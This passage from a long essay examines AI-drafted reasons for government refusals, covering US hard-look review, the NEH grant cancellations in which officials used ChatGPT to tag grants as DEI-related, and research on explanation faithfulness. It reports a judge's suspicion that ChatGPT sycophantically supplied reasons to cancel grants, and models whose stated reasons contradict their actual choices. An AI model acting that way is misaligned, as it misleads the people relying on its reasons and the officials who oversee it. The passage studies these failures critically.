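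The study tested 20 language models on 420 refused requests, half of which had several grounds for refusal. The requests fell under seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance, public housing and student aid. Fixed rules determined each decision, and the models only explained it, producing 141,750 explanations. An explanation passed if changing the facts it cited could reverse the refusal without changing what the person had asked for.

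When a refusal has several grounds, an explanation is adequate only if it cites at least one changeable fact from each. Suppose the unemployment claim is refused both because it was filed late without a good excuse and because the applicant's savings are too high. Filing on time or having a good excuse would remove the first ground, but the claim would still fail because of the savings. A letter that mentions only the deadline is therefore accurate but inadequate.

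When a refusal had several grounds, citing only one of them almost never helped in six of the seven sets of rules. The five most advanced commercial models passed in 92% to 99% of cases where a refusal had more than one ground, and the eleven smallest models passed in 23% to 70%. When there were four or more grounds, the commercial models passed in only 84% of cases on average.

Checking whether the stated reasons were correct did not help find the failures. It scored 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Arunkumar V asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna whether changing the facts named in an explanation would get the request approved, the model's ratings scored 0.97. A reviewer who signs refusal letters should probably ask the same question.

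Telling three smaller models to state exactly what the person should change did not help, and the changes they proposed reversed the refusal only 17% to 21% of the time. Asking for every rule behind the refusal worked much better. It raised the pass rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had most room to improve. Giving the three smaller models a complete list of the grounds for refusal, calculated from the rules, brought their average pass rate to 95%.

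Some applicants cannot succeed whatever they change. In the three US eligibility systems, this was true of 45% to 86% of refusals with several grounds, because facts the applicants could not change, such as citizenship, were enough to bar them. An honest explanation would tell these applicants that no change would help, but the study did not measure how often models did so. The percentages count every combination of facts equally, so they do not describe real applicants. The study also simplified the rules and used a language model to identify which facts each explanation cited. A human check of 200 explanations reached the same verdict on 95% of them.

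An authority with fixed rules should therefore calculate all the grounds and use the language model only to put them into words. If a language model made the decision itself, there is no list of grounds, and the authority has to rerun the file with each change it plans to mention. None of the three changes in the city's letter would have been enough if a separate rule also bars anyone whose landlord has not signed the form and this applicant's landlord has not signed it.

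## Reviewing a decision on the reasons it gives

An applicant who is told why a claim failed still needs an appeal body or a court to overturn the refusal. In the United States, people who challenge federal agencies mostly rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which tells courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges applying this test, in what lawyers call *hard-look review*, ask whether the agency considered the relevant matters and explained its choice rationally. Because they review the agency's reasoning rather than make the choice themselves, they can uphold a decision they dislike or set aside one they would have made.

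### What a reviewing court asks

A court first needs to know what information the agency had when it decided. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the transport secretary had approved a six-lane motorway through a public park in Memphis. A statute allowed this only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative, and the secretary had not explained why there was none. The government relied on sworn statements written for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court refused to accept these in place of the record and sent the case back for review of everything the secretary had before him when he decided.

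The court then compares the agency's reasons with that record. The standard list of faults comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A decision is arbitrary if the agency:

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence
- gave an explanation too implausible to reflect expertise or a mere difference of opinion

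In *State Farm*, the road safety agency had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. It cancelled the requirement in 1981 because manufacturers planned to fit nearly all cars with automatic belts that people could easily detach. The ease of detaching the belts was a reason to doubt them, but not airbags, and the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. All nine justices found this omission arbitrary.

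The agency must also defend its decision with the reasons it gave at the time. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the financial regulator had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought while the company was reorganising. It said that earlier court rulings on fairness required this. The Supreme Court disagreed about those rulings, and it refused to uphold the order based on the regulator's expertise because the regulator hadn't relied on that expertise when it decided. The regulator then made the same decision again, citing its expertise, and the Court upheld it in 1947. *Chenery* therefore stops an agency's lawyers from supplying new reasons in court, but it lets the agency decide again with better reasons, which a language model can write in minutes.

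Finally, a court may ask whether the stated reason was the real one, though it seldom does. *Overton Park* allowed judges to question officials who had made no formal findings. If officials did make findings, the challenger needs strong evidence of bad faith, as in the *Morgan* cases about livestock fees.

The best-known example is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The commerce secretary wanted to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census and said the Justice Department needed the answers to protect minority voters. But internal documents showed that he had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. One majority of five justices found the choice itself reasonable on the evidence, but a different majority of five held that the stated reason was contrived. The decision passed the ordinary *State Farm* test and failed only because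 the reason was not genuine. The Court also said that judges may not reject a stated reason merely because officials had unstated ones as well.

The Supreme Court has applied hard-look review unevenly in recent years. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), it unanimously let the communications regulator relax limits on media ownership, although the regulator had little data on how this would affect ownership by women and minorities. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), it voted 5–4 to suspend an air pollution plan for 23 states because the agency had probably not explained whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out. A year later, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an environmental review of more than 3,600 pages for an 88-mile railway in Utah. The Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how much detail such a review needs.

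These cases concerned general rules and a large project, but they suggest that an AI drafting tool would help an agency more by catching an unanswered objection, like the one in *Ohio*, than by adding hundreds of pages.

### How ChatGPT helped select grants to cancel

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. Scholarly associations, writers and researchers sued in New York. The judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), describes in unusual detail how officials used a language model and what they did with the reasons it gave.

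The president had recently ordered agencies to stop funding work connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology", so NEH staff rated past grants for connections to these subjects. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office the president had created, then took over. Neither had worked in government before or reviewed humanities projects.

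Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had rated as unrelated to the orders. He pasted short project descriptions from a spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to begin with yes or no, add a brief explanation, and respond "factually in less than 120 characters". Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

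ChatGPT answered yes for all of these projects:

| Project | Link to DEI, according to ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Edition of laws inscribed in ancient Rome | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
| Digital copies of old Boston Pops concert recordings | They share "valuable cultural heritage" |
| Digital display of historical books with movable flaps | It promotes "inclusivity in digitization efforts" |
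| New course of study in medical humanities | It improves the well-being of future medical students |
| History of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | The industry influenced local officials |
| Documentary on the Colfax massacre of Black Americans in 1873 | The event "significantly impacted Black civil rights" |

A 120-character limit leaves room for about twenty words, enough for a conclusion and one supporting fact but not for anything against the conclusion. ChatGPT did not always keep to the limit. Its answer about plastics runs to nearly 180 characters and ends with "#DEI", with no explanation of the connection.

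McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the two men wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them. Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*. The suspicion is plausible, but nobody tested it. The prompt's wording is a simpler explanation, because almost any humanities project relates "at all" to a term as broad as diversity. ChatGPT also answered no for some projects, so it was not agreeing to everything. A tester could have submitted the same descriptions with a definition of DEI, or asked whether each project was free of DEI content, and counted how many answers contradicted the originals.

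One pair of ChatGPT's answers comes close to a swap test. Both projects involved discussions with or about military veterans. ChatGPT linked the project on Chinese American veterans to DEI because it would recognise their contributions, but cleared the one in West Texas because it "focuses on veterans". McMahon treated the difference as racial. The project descriptions also differed in other ways, so the pair is weaker evidence than a controlled test, but ChatGPT's stated reason for the first answer included the ethnic group. Fox also testified that he agreed with ChatGPT about the Colfax documentary because the film focused on a single race.

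### The acting chair's signature

The statute gives the NEH's chair the power to award these grants, with the advice of a council. The acting chair, Michael McDonald, received the final lists with a column headed "DEI Rationale", but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the entries. He testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. When lawyers showed him examples, he agreed that several made no sense and said that the entry on the books with movable flaps "mischaracterizes the grant".

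McDonald had objected at the time, writing to Fox on 1 April that there was no justification for cancelling a project if the rationale showed no DEI component. But he added that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. McDonald still called himself "the final decider" in his testimony, but he could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled similar ones. McMahon concluded that DOGE had made the decisions and used McDonald's name. DOGE had typed his signature on the letters and sent them from an address outside the NEH.

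Those letters gave a third set of reasons. The version McMahon quotes says that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, that the NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda, and that the grant failed to comply with its terms. DOGE had not found that any individual recipient had broken the terms. The letter does not mention DEI or ChatGPT. A scholar who received it could not have learned from it that the government objected to the phrase "Jewish thought" in a description of ancient manuscripts, or that nobody had opened the application.

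The plaintiffs learned it only because they won a dispute about the record. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which showed how officials had chosen the grants or that they had used AI. McMahon ruled in December 2025 that a record must include "all documents and materials directly or indirectly considered by agency decisionmakers", and allowed the plaintiffs to demand more. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including the prompt and the AI's answers. Without the prompt and answers, the judge would have had to review a form letter. Agencies can often withhold internal deliberations, so other courts may not always order the release of prompts.

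### What the judgment decided

Some press reports describe the judgment of 7 May 2026 as a finding that the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious. It contains no such ruling. McMahon held that the cancellations were unlawful on three other grounds:

- They violated the First Amendment, because the government penalised grant holders for viewpoints it associated with DEI and for their perceived association with the previous administration.
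- They violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because officials used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose the grants.
- DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants.

McMahon did not decide the claim under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Supreme Court's 2025 emergency orders on cancelled education and research grants had suggested that many such claims belong in the Court of Federal Claims. The writers and researchers conceded that the orders appeared to bar their claim from McMahon's court, but reserved the right to raise it on appeal. Since they had won everything they asked for on other grounds, she chose to wait for a full Supreme Court decision on the point. The emergency orders, which contained little reasoning, therefore helped keep a federal court from ruling on whether ChatGPT's reasons were good enough.

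The confusion in the press may come from an earlier stage of the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* notes that McMahon temporarily suspended the cancellations in 2025 because they probably violated the First Amendment and the Administrative Procedure Act. But she explained in her 2026 opinion that the Administrative Procedure Act finding rested on the constitutional violation, so even in 2025 she had not found the reasoning behind the cancellations inadequate.

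The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and copied the answers into its lists, and the government could not name one case in which Fox had disagreed with an answer and spared the grant. Under the Quebec courts' guidelines, judges likewise cannot blame a tool for their errors. The same principle should apply well beyond this case, because otherwise an agency could escape responsibility for using a forbidden ground by having software apply it.

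McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, reported that the government appealed on 6 July 2026 and had to comply with the ruling during the appeal. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* still listed the writers' case as ongoing in late August.

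If a court had applied hard-look review, the cancellations would almost certainly have failed. Congress had told the NEH to support work on minority and tribal cultures, so cancelling projects for covering those subjects relied on a factor Congress had excluded. DOGE ignored important aspects of each project by not reading the applications. The entry on movable flaps contradicted the description it was supposed to summarise, and the link between ancient Roman laws and DEI is implausible on any definition of DEI.

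### Whether existing law can handle model-written reasons

Scholars disagreed about AI and agency reasoning well before this case. In 2017 Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that agencies could use machine learning, even for important decisions, within existing US administrative law doctrine. In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, Coglianese still holds that an agency may rely on an AI tool if it can validate the tool by showing that it reliably does what it is supposed to do. He does not extend this to a chatbot's answer on its own.

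Coglianese's example is the US limit on ozone in the air, now 70 parts per billion. When he asked ChatGPT where the limit should be, it confidently recommended 60. He compares such answers to the opinions of an overconfident taxi driver. The environment agency could not lawfully adopt that figure just because ChatGPT recommended it, because the agency would have to examine the health evidence and compare alternatives itself. It also could not validate the answer by checking how often the model is right, since it sets only one national standard for each pollutant.

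He also describes an earlier DOGE project in which staff asked a language model which veterans' health service contracts were not "directly supporting patient care". The model flagged contracts for critical safety equipment. The employee who wrote the code later said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

Coglianese's approach works best for repeated decisions with a known right answer, such as whether a claim arrived within 30 days. It is harder to apply to "good cause", where the only benchmark may be what officials decided in the past. A tool that reproduces those decisions will also reproduce any hidden grounds behind them. Validation also measures a tool's average performance, while a person who has lost wants to know what happened in one case. Coglianese also says that deliberately refusing to use a tool that agencies have shown to be better than humans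 would almost certainly be arbitrary. That seems too strong, because *State Farm* requires a rational explanation and an agency could probably give one, for instance that the tool makes fewer mistakes overall but nobody can explain the ones it makes.

Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, argue that the law already requires people to take a substantial part in the work. They start from a DOGE plan to use AI to help cancel half of all federal regulations. Under the plan, a human would have spent 12 minutes reviewing each AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second on each public comment. Ascher and Lewis think an agency that approved a model's choices this way would not have deliberated at all and would risk a finding that its reasons were contrived.

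Their most useful point is that an agency using a language model should explain how it chose the model, what it asked, how it checked the answers and why it considers them reliable, just as courts have long required agencies that rely on mathematical models to explain the assumptions and defend them against criticism. DOGE could not have met this standard for the NEH grants, because Fox could not say how ChatGPT interpreted the central term in the prompt.

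Ascher and Lewis are less convincing when they suggest that a model might breach the rule against officials with closed minds. They concede that, as far as they know, nobody has ever met the demanding standard for proving such a breach. A prompt that fixes the answer in advance is also closer to a rule than to a prejudice, and agencies may adopt rules if they can defend them. They also acknowledge that agencies may never hand over as much work to models as the DOGE proposal described.

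Ping, in *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, sets three conditions for an AI tool that makes agency decisions. Its decisions must fit the evidence, its explanations must be detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the result, and the explanations must match the process the model followed. Ping derives the third condition from *Chenery*, since an explanation composed after the decision resembles a reason lawyers make up for trial. She doubts that a model's written reasoning can meet this condition yet. Models sometimes start on one line of reasoning and switch at the last moment, and writing out the steps can make a model appear more confident, which hides some of the usual signs of invented facts.

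The third condition is a good one, but *Chenery* supports it only in part, because its rule is about timing. The agency must have given its reasons when it decided, so a letter that a model composes to fit a fixed result still meets the rule if the agency adopts it and sends it with the decision. *Department of Commerce* comes closer to what Ping wants, because the court examined whether the reason was genuine. But the officials in that case had built a story around a goal they did not disclose, whereas nobody contrives anything when a postcode influences a model and the official who signs the letter believes the reasons in it.

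In The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (2026), Arvind Salem argues that an agency cannot know whether it relied on a forbidden factor if it cannot tell which factors its model used. He begins with Arkansas, where an algorithm cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". Courts cannot read human officials' minds either, so they check procedures instead. Salem thinks they should hesitate to do the same for AI, because agencies have to use fallible people but can choose not to use AI. Officials also swear an oath, and laws on whistleblowing and public records encourage them to be honest.

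The issue is whether race changes a model's results, which an agency can test. Salem goes too far in suggesting that a model trained on racist social media posts has in some sense considered race whenever an agency uses it. That standard would also disqualify an official who once read a racist newspaper. The people who use a model also remain under oath, and the NEH case shows that a court can obtain their prompts. But Salem is right that vendors often control the information needed to examine a model, and that a court should not accept good procedure in place of tests the agency could have run.

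### What hard-look review catches and misses

Understanding which faults a judge can see changes how the dispute looks. Suppose a federal agency refuses the late unemployment claim and the applicant sues. The table lists five things the agency might have done.

| What the agency did | Fault | Visible from the letter and the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the hospital certificate | Missed an important aspect | Yes |
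| Wrote that the hospital stay was in February, though the certificate says March | Contradicted the evidence | Yes |
| Counted an earlier claim against the applicant, which the statute forbids | Relied on an excluded factor | Yes |
| Explained only in court why the hospital stay was no excuse | Gave the reason too late | Yes |
| Cited the late filing and the weak excuse, though the postcode tipped the result | Relied on an excluded factor without saying so | No |

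The first four faults are common in careless AI drafts, and hard-look review deals with them well. It is stricter than the formal European tests in two respects, because a US court needs no separate claim to reject reasons that contradict the file or rest on a forbidden ground. The fifth version would survive hard-look review because it is coherent, fits the evidence, and came with the decision.

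The NEH case was easy partly because the rationales were so poor. A better-prepared office could have given a current model all the applications and asked for a page on each project's weaknesses. The page on an edition of Roman laws might have listed overlap with existing work and the lack of a plan for reaching general readers. Nearly every grant has some weakness like this, so most of the criticisms could have been true. A judge reading one such page would probably have upheld the cancellation, even though the office had chosen the project for cancellation for the same forbidden reason as in the actual case.

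Evidence outside the stated reasons would still have exposed that office. Fox kept lists labelled "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", and searched grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "immigrants". A court could also have checked whether the surviving grants had the same weaknesses as the terminated ones, although hard-look review usually examines one decision at a time.

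The record hinders as well as helps the applicant with the postcode. Rerunning the claim with another postcode would produce new evidence, and courts mostly limit both sides to what the agency had when it decided. The main exception requires a strong showing of bad faith, which is hard to make against an official who sincerely believed the letter. The applicant may therefore need the results of the rerun to justify asking for it.

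A claimant who wins because the reasons were inadequate may still gain little. The court normally sends the case back, and the agency may refuse the claim again with better reasons, as the regulator did after *Chenery*. If the agency instructs the same system to write a new letter defending the old result, it improves the wording without reconsidering the claim. The court should at least require a person to decide the claim afresh before anyone drafts new reasons.

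The duty that Ascher and Lewis describe could get around the problem with the record. If an agency must justify its choice of tool, it should have to test the tool before using it and put the results in the record, along with the prompts and the model version. An applicant could then see whether postcodes had affected the test results. If the agency had never checked, the applicant could argue that it had overlooked an important aspect of the problem, the reliability of its tool. This ordinary *State Farm* argument would not require the applicant to prove that the postcode had decided their own claim.

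## Holding later rulings to earlier reasons

When a court reviews a refusal, it compares the stated reasons with one person's file. But the same reasons usually apply to other people's cases too, so they can also serve as a standard for the authority's later rulings.

### Schauer's argument

The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer explained how reasons reach beyond the case at hand in *Giving Reasons* (1995). Suppose an authority refuses the unemployment claim that came four days late. It explains that a hospital stay excuses delay only if the claimant left hospital less than a week before the deadline. Applied to this refusal, Schauer's argument has four steps:

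1. The result concerns one claimant, while the reason concerns everyone who files late after a hospital stay.
2. A reason has to be more general than the result it supports. An authority that refused this claim "because of the facts of this claim" would only have repeated the result.
3. By offering the one-week test as a reason, the authority accepts that the test counts wherever it applies. It can't sensibly use the test against this claimant and call it irrelevant to the next.
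4. Readers can therefore expect the authority to apply the test again. A claimant who leaves hospital three days before the deadline may take a few more days to recover before filing.

The commitment is provisional. The authority may depart from its test when a later case involves something weightier, such as a death in the family, but it then has to explain the difference. Anyone who gives a reason also partly decides cases they have not yet seen, which is why Kavanaugh worries about the "lock-in effect" of early opinions.

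Even on a narrow reading, the first ruling should also rule out weaker excuses of the same kind. The first claimant was four days late and had 25 days left after leaving hospital. If that excuse was too weak, then a claimant who was ten days late and had 27 days left should also be refused, unless they can add something new. Software can check this kind of consistency just by comparing dates.

### Ways out of the commitment

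Some philosophers reject the third step. They argue that a fact can justify one decision without any principle behind it, because how much the fact matters depends on everything else in the situation. That may be true of choosing a friend, but an authority that reasoned this way could never tell a claimant what would have changed the result.

A more practical objection is that reasons can be too vague to commit anyone. *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?* (Stevens 2020) discusses *Dillon v. Legg*, a 1968 California case about a mother who saw a car kill her child. The court let her sue the driver for her emotional injury if the driver could reasonably have foreseen it. But it held that no fixed rule could determine when such an injury was foreseeable, and offered only guidelines. Later judges could extend or limit the ruling almost as they liked until 1989, when California's Supreme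 Court turned the guidelines into firm requirements. So a vague reason can eventually become a constraint on later rulings.

Adjudicators can also *distinguish* an earlier ruling by pointing to a difference that makes its reason inapplicable. A tribunal that rejected a late claim from someone with a broken arm might accept one from someone who had heart surgery. The distinction may be a sensible refinement or just an excuse. The test is whether the tribunal will apply it again when a third late claimant has had heart surgery.

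Giving many reasons can also weaken the commitment. Suppose the authority cites the short hospital stay, an earlier late claim and the claimant's access to a phone. If each ground was enough by itself, the authority is committed to rule the same way in later cases where any one of them applies. If only the combination was enough, the authority is committed only in cases that share all three, and there may be none. A drafting tool that lists every available ground makes this ambiguity more common, so the adjudicator should have to mark which grounds would have been enough alone.

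Finally, judges sometimes decide narrowly on purpose. According to the Harvard Law Review comment *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the communications regulator's power to act against even "fleeting expletives" on air but, as in 1978, avoided defining how far the Constitution lets the regulator go. Such caution makes sense for judges who expect harder cases, but much less for an authority that issues thousands of similar refusals a year and has already seen most of the variations.

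### How the law enforces consistency

Courts enforce the commitment mainly through precedent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a precedent has practical as well as theoretical authority. A decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which a court made it are good grounds for thinking it correct. Practical authority can require a later judge to follow a decision even if the judge thinks it is wrong. The later judge needs to know the reason to apply it, which is why the Supreme Court's unexplained emergency orders caused so much trouble.

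US agencies are freer than lower courts to change their minds, but they must do so openly. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Fox* (2009). For years the communications regulator had generally tolerated a single swear word on live television, then it began to treat such words as indecent. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2009), it found two awards shows indecent on this basis but imposed no sanctions. The Supreme Court held that an agency must show that it knows it is changing position and must have good reasons for the new policy, but doesn't have to prove that they are better than the old ones. The Court thus rejected an appeals court's view that a change of policy needs a fuller explanation than a new policy does. An agency may still need to say more if it contradicts its own earlier findings of fact, or if people have relied on the old policy.

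Car dealers' reliance on an earlier policy was decisive in *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2016), a Supreme Court case. For decades the Labor Department had accepted that dealers need not pay overtime to service advisers, the staff who discuss repairs with customers, and dealers had built their pay systems around that view. In 2011 the department reversed its position with almost no explanation. The justices held by six votes to two that courts should give the new interpretation no controlling weight, and they treated an "unexplained inconsistency" in an agency's policy as a reason to find a change arbitrary.

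In *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court reduced the rule to two questions: did the agency change an existing policy, and if so, did it show awareness of the change and offer good reasons? The FDA had refused more than a million applications to sell flavoured e-cigarettes. Two applicants complained that it had demanded stronger scientific evidence than its guidance had led them to expect. The Court unanimously rejected this complaint because the guidance was loose enough to be consistent with the refusals.

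The applicants did better where the FDA had been specific. It had called their marketing plans "critical", then decided not to read them "for the sake of efficiency". The FDA did not deny this, but argued that reading the plans would have made no difference. The justices sent that question back to the appeals court. An authority that tells claimants to send a medical certificate and then lets its AI system skip the attachments would be in a similar position.

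The e-cigarette case also involved an internal memo that treated the lack of certain studies as a "fatal flaw". The FDA had replaced the memo and said it had not relied on it, and the justices presumed this was true. An AI system's standing instructions could conflict with published guidance in the same way, and claimants would need the system's logs to rebut a similar presumption.

German law reaches a similar result through the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment. An authority with a settled practice needs a proper reason to depart from it in a single case.

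### Reasons that did not cause the first ruling

These rules matter for AI because they work even when the stated reason is a rationalization. In the postcode example, the authority's refusal letter cited the late filing and the weak excuse, although the postcode made the difference. Suppose a claimant across the river then files four days late after a similar hospital stay, and the system recommends acceptance. If nobody compares the two cases, both results stand.

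If the authority checks each draft against the grounds in its earlier letters, it will find the conflict. The official must then refuse the second claim, accept it and reopen the first, or state a relevant difference between them. The official cannot write in a letter that the difference is which side of the river the claimant lives on. The first letter therefore limits how much the postcode can affect later decisions, even though it misstated the cause of the first refusal.

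An official can restore consistency between two rulings by refusing both claims, which treats the claimants equally but helps neither. The authority should therefore have to reconsider the first ruling whenever it finds a conflict. The check also requires specific reasons, because a reason like "the excuse was insufficient" conflicts with almost no other ruling.

A language model can also invent a plausible distinction between any two files in seconds, such as that the second claimant "had further to travel". The authority can test the distinction by applying it to past rulings. If the distinction would reverse 40 of the last 500 refusals, the authority must either reopen those 40 or drop it. Human tribunals rarely have time for this test, but an authority with searchable files does.

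### Whether readers can predict the next ruling

Stated reasons can constrain later rulings only if readers can work out from them what those rulings should be. Researchers measure this as *counterfactual simulatability*, the extent to which an explanation helps someone predict a model's answers in related cases. A reader sees a case and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer in a slightly different case, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers compare both predictions with the model's actual answer.

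Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients who might have heart disease and who differ in at most two respects. Five other language models acted as readers. Explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Mayne and Kang's team also divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

gain achieved = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (100% − accuracy without)

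On this measure, explanations closed an average of 11% to 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. Results varied widely by task, from 43% for diabetes diagnoses to 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Discretionary rulings are probably more like the moral dilemmas.

Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men, the opposite of what anyone relying on its stated principle would have predicted.

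Explanations seem to help people less than they help language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. In the same study, explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. A tribunal that wants to know whether claimants can use its opinions should therefore test those opinions on people.

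The kind of explanation may matter too. In the second study in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used 1,204 pairs of questions about short texts. Reasoning written before the answer improved exact predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations written afterwards improved them by only three to four. A published opinion usually resembles an explanation written afterwards. But their first study found no such advantage for step-by-step reasoning. Much of the gain in the second study also came from information about the texts, since one model's reasoning helped predict other models almost as well. Fluency hardly helped, and quoting the most influential sentence worked far better than having a language model rewrite it smoothly.

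When language models act as readers, they may mostly solve the case themselves instead of relying on the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) suspect this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* because adding an explanation often left the readers' predictions unchanged. That does not prove that the readers ignored the explanations, since on several sets of texts they could already predict more than 70% of a model's outputs without seeing any explanation or earlier answers. Poché and colleagues therefore recommend including many cases that the model gets wrong, because only those distinguish the model's behaviour from what a sensible reader would do. For a tribunal, these would be the rulings that surprise experienced lawyers.

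Developers can train a model to give reasoning that lets a reader predict its other answers. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) tests a method that rewards such reasoning, and some of its test questions are about law. The method helped much more with planted hints than with ordinary questions. It did not carry over to hints that argue against an answer, such as a note warning officials to distrust a certain hospital's certificates. The training also does not favor proper grounds over improper ones, so a model could become fully open about deferring to a professor without deferring any less.

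Karvonen and colleagues tried training models to explain their own odd behaviour. The trained explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones with confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

It is also unclear whether a model explains itself better than an outsider could. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that models had special access to their own workings. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage, but explanations by unrelated models that had given the same answer still achieved 88% to 95% of the gain from a model's own explanations. These findings are discouraging for anyone who hopes that opinions reveal what caused a ruling. They matter less for consistency, because a reason can bind later rulings whoever wrote it.

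### One opinion and a hundred new rulings

Suppose an AI tribunal publishes an opinion on what counts as "good cause" for a late claim, then decides 100 new claims. Experienced benefit advisers predict 70 of the new rulings correctly when they know only the result of the first case, and 88 when they have also read the opinion.

The gain is 18 percentage points, out of a possible 30, so the opinion closed 60% of the gap:

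(88 − 70) / (100 − 70) = 0.60

This is well above the best average that Mayne and colleagues found. It is worth looking at which predictions changed, because the same totals can hide different patterns. Here is one possibility:

| | Right with the opinion | Wrong with the opinion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| Wrong without it | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| **Total** | **88** | **12** | **100** |

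With the opinion, 22 predictions changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Chance would almost never produce such an uneven split, but the size of the gain in accuracy is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 27 points.

The gain shows that the tribunal's rulings follow a pattern and that the opinion describes much of it in a way advisers can use, but not that the stated grounds caused the rulings. If other advisers correctly predict 86 rulings from an opinion that a different model wrote for the same result, then any competent account of the law would produce most of the gain. Some advisers should also get a second try without any opinion, in case people improve simply by thinking about the cases again.

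The 12 failed predictions are the most useful part of the test. If nine of them involve claimants from across the river, the tester has a strong reason to run a swap test on postcodes, even if nobody had suspected that postcodes mattered. Some failures may be unavoidable. If the system gives its usual answer only 95% of the time, even a perfect reader would average 95 correct predictions, and the opinion would have achieved 18 of 25 possible points, or 72%.

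A small gain isn't always a fault. If a statute bars every late claim, advisers will predict nearly everything without reading the opinion.

### When the model changes

A provider can replace a model overnight while the authority's guidance and past opinions stay on its website. The new version may apply "good cause" more strictly than the old one, even though no official decided that it should.

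The authority can estimate how many results a software update would change by running the old and new versions on old files before it switches. Suppose that, in 1,000 late claims, two runs of the old version disagree on 20, and the old and new versions disagree on 60. The update then accounts for about 40 changed results, or 4%. If the authority decides 100,000 such claims a year, about 4,000 people will get a different result because of the update.

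The authority should then sort the changed results. Some will correct old mistakes, and the authority should consider reopening those cases. Others will be new mistakes, which it should fix before the switch. The rest will be changes in how the system uses its discretion, such as requiring a longer hospital stay, and these are in substance changes of policy.

It is unclear whether a US court would treat them that way. An agency would argue that it has changed nothing, because the wording of its guidance is the same. A claimant could reply that the Court in *Encino* faulted unexplained inconsistency, and that waiting to recover before filing was reasonable under the earlier rulings. But in *Encino* the Labor Department had changed its position in a formal rule, and judges may hesitate to treat a shift of four percentage points as a change of policy. A legislature could settle the matter by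 requiring authorities to announce and explain any update that changes more than a set share of results.

The prediction test is useful here too. If advisers who use the old opinion predict 88 of the old version's rulings but only 74 of the new version's, the opinion no longer describes how the tribunal decides. The authority should then adjust the system until its rulings fit the opinion again, or publish a new opinion. An update could also change how informative the explanations are. Mayne and colleagues saw signs that one model's explanations became more predictive late in its training, but other updates may not have the same effect.

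### An AI interpreter with no court above it

In the examples so far, someone could always overrule the AI system. Suppose instead that a city adopts a charter and makes an AI system its final interpreter. The system first rules that the charter's guarantee of "fair notice" requires 30 days, then later rules that ten days are enough.

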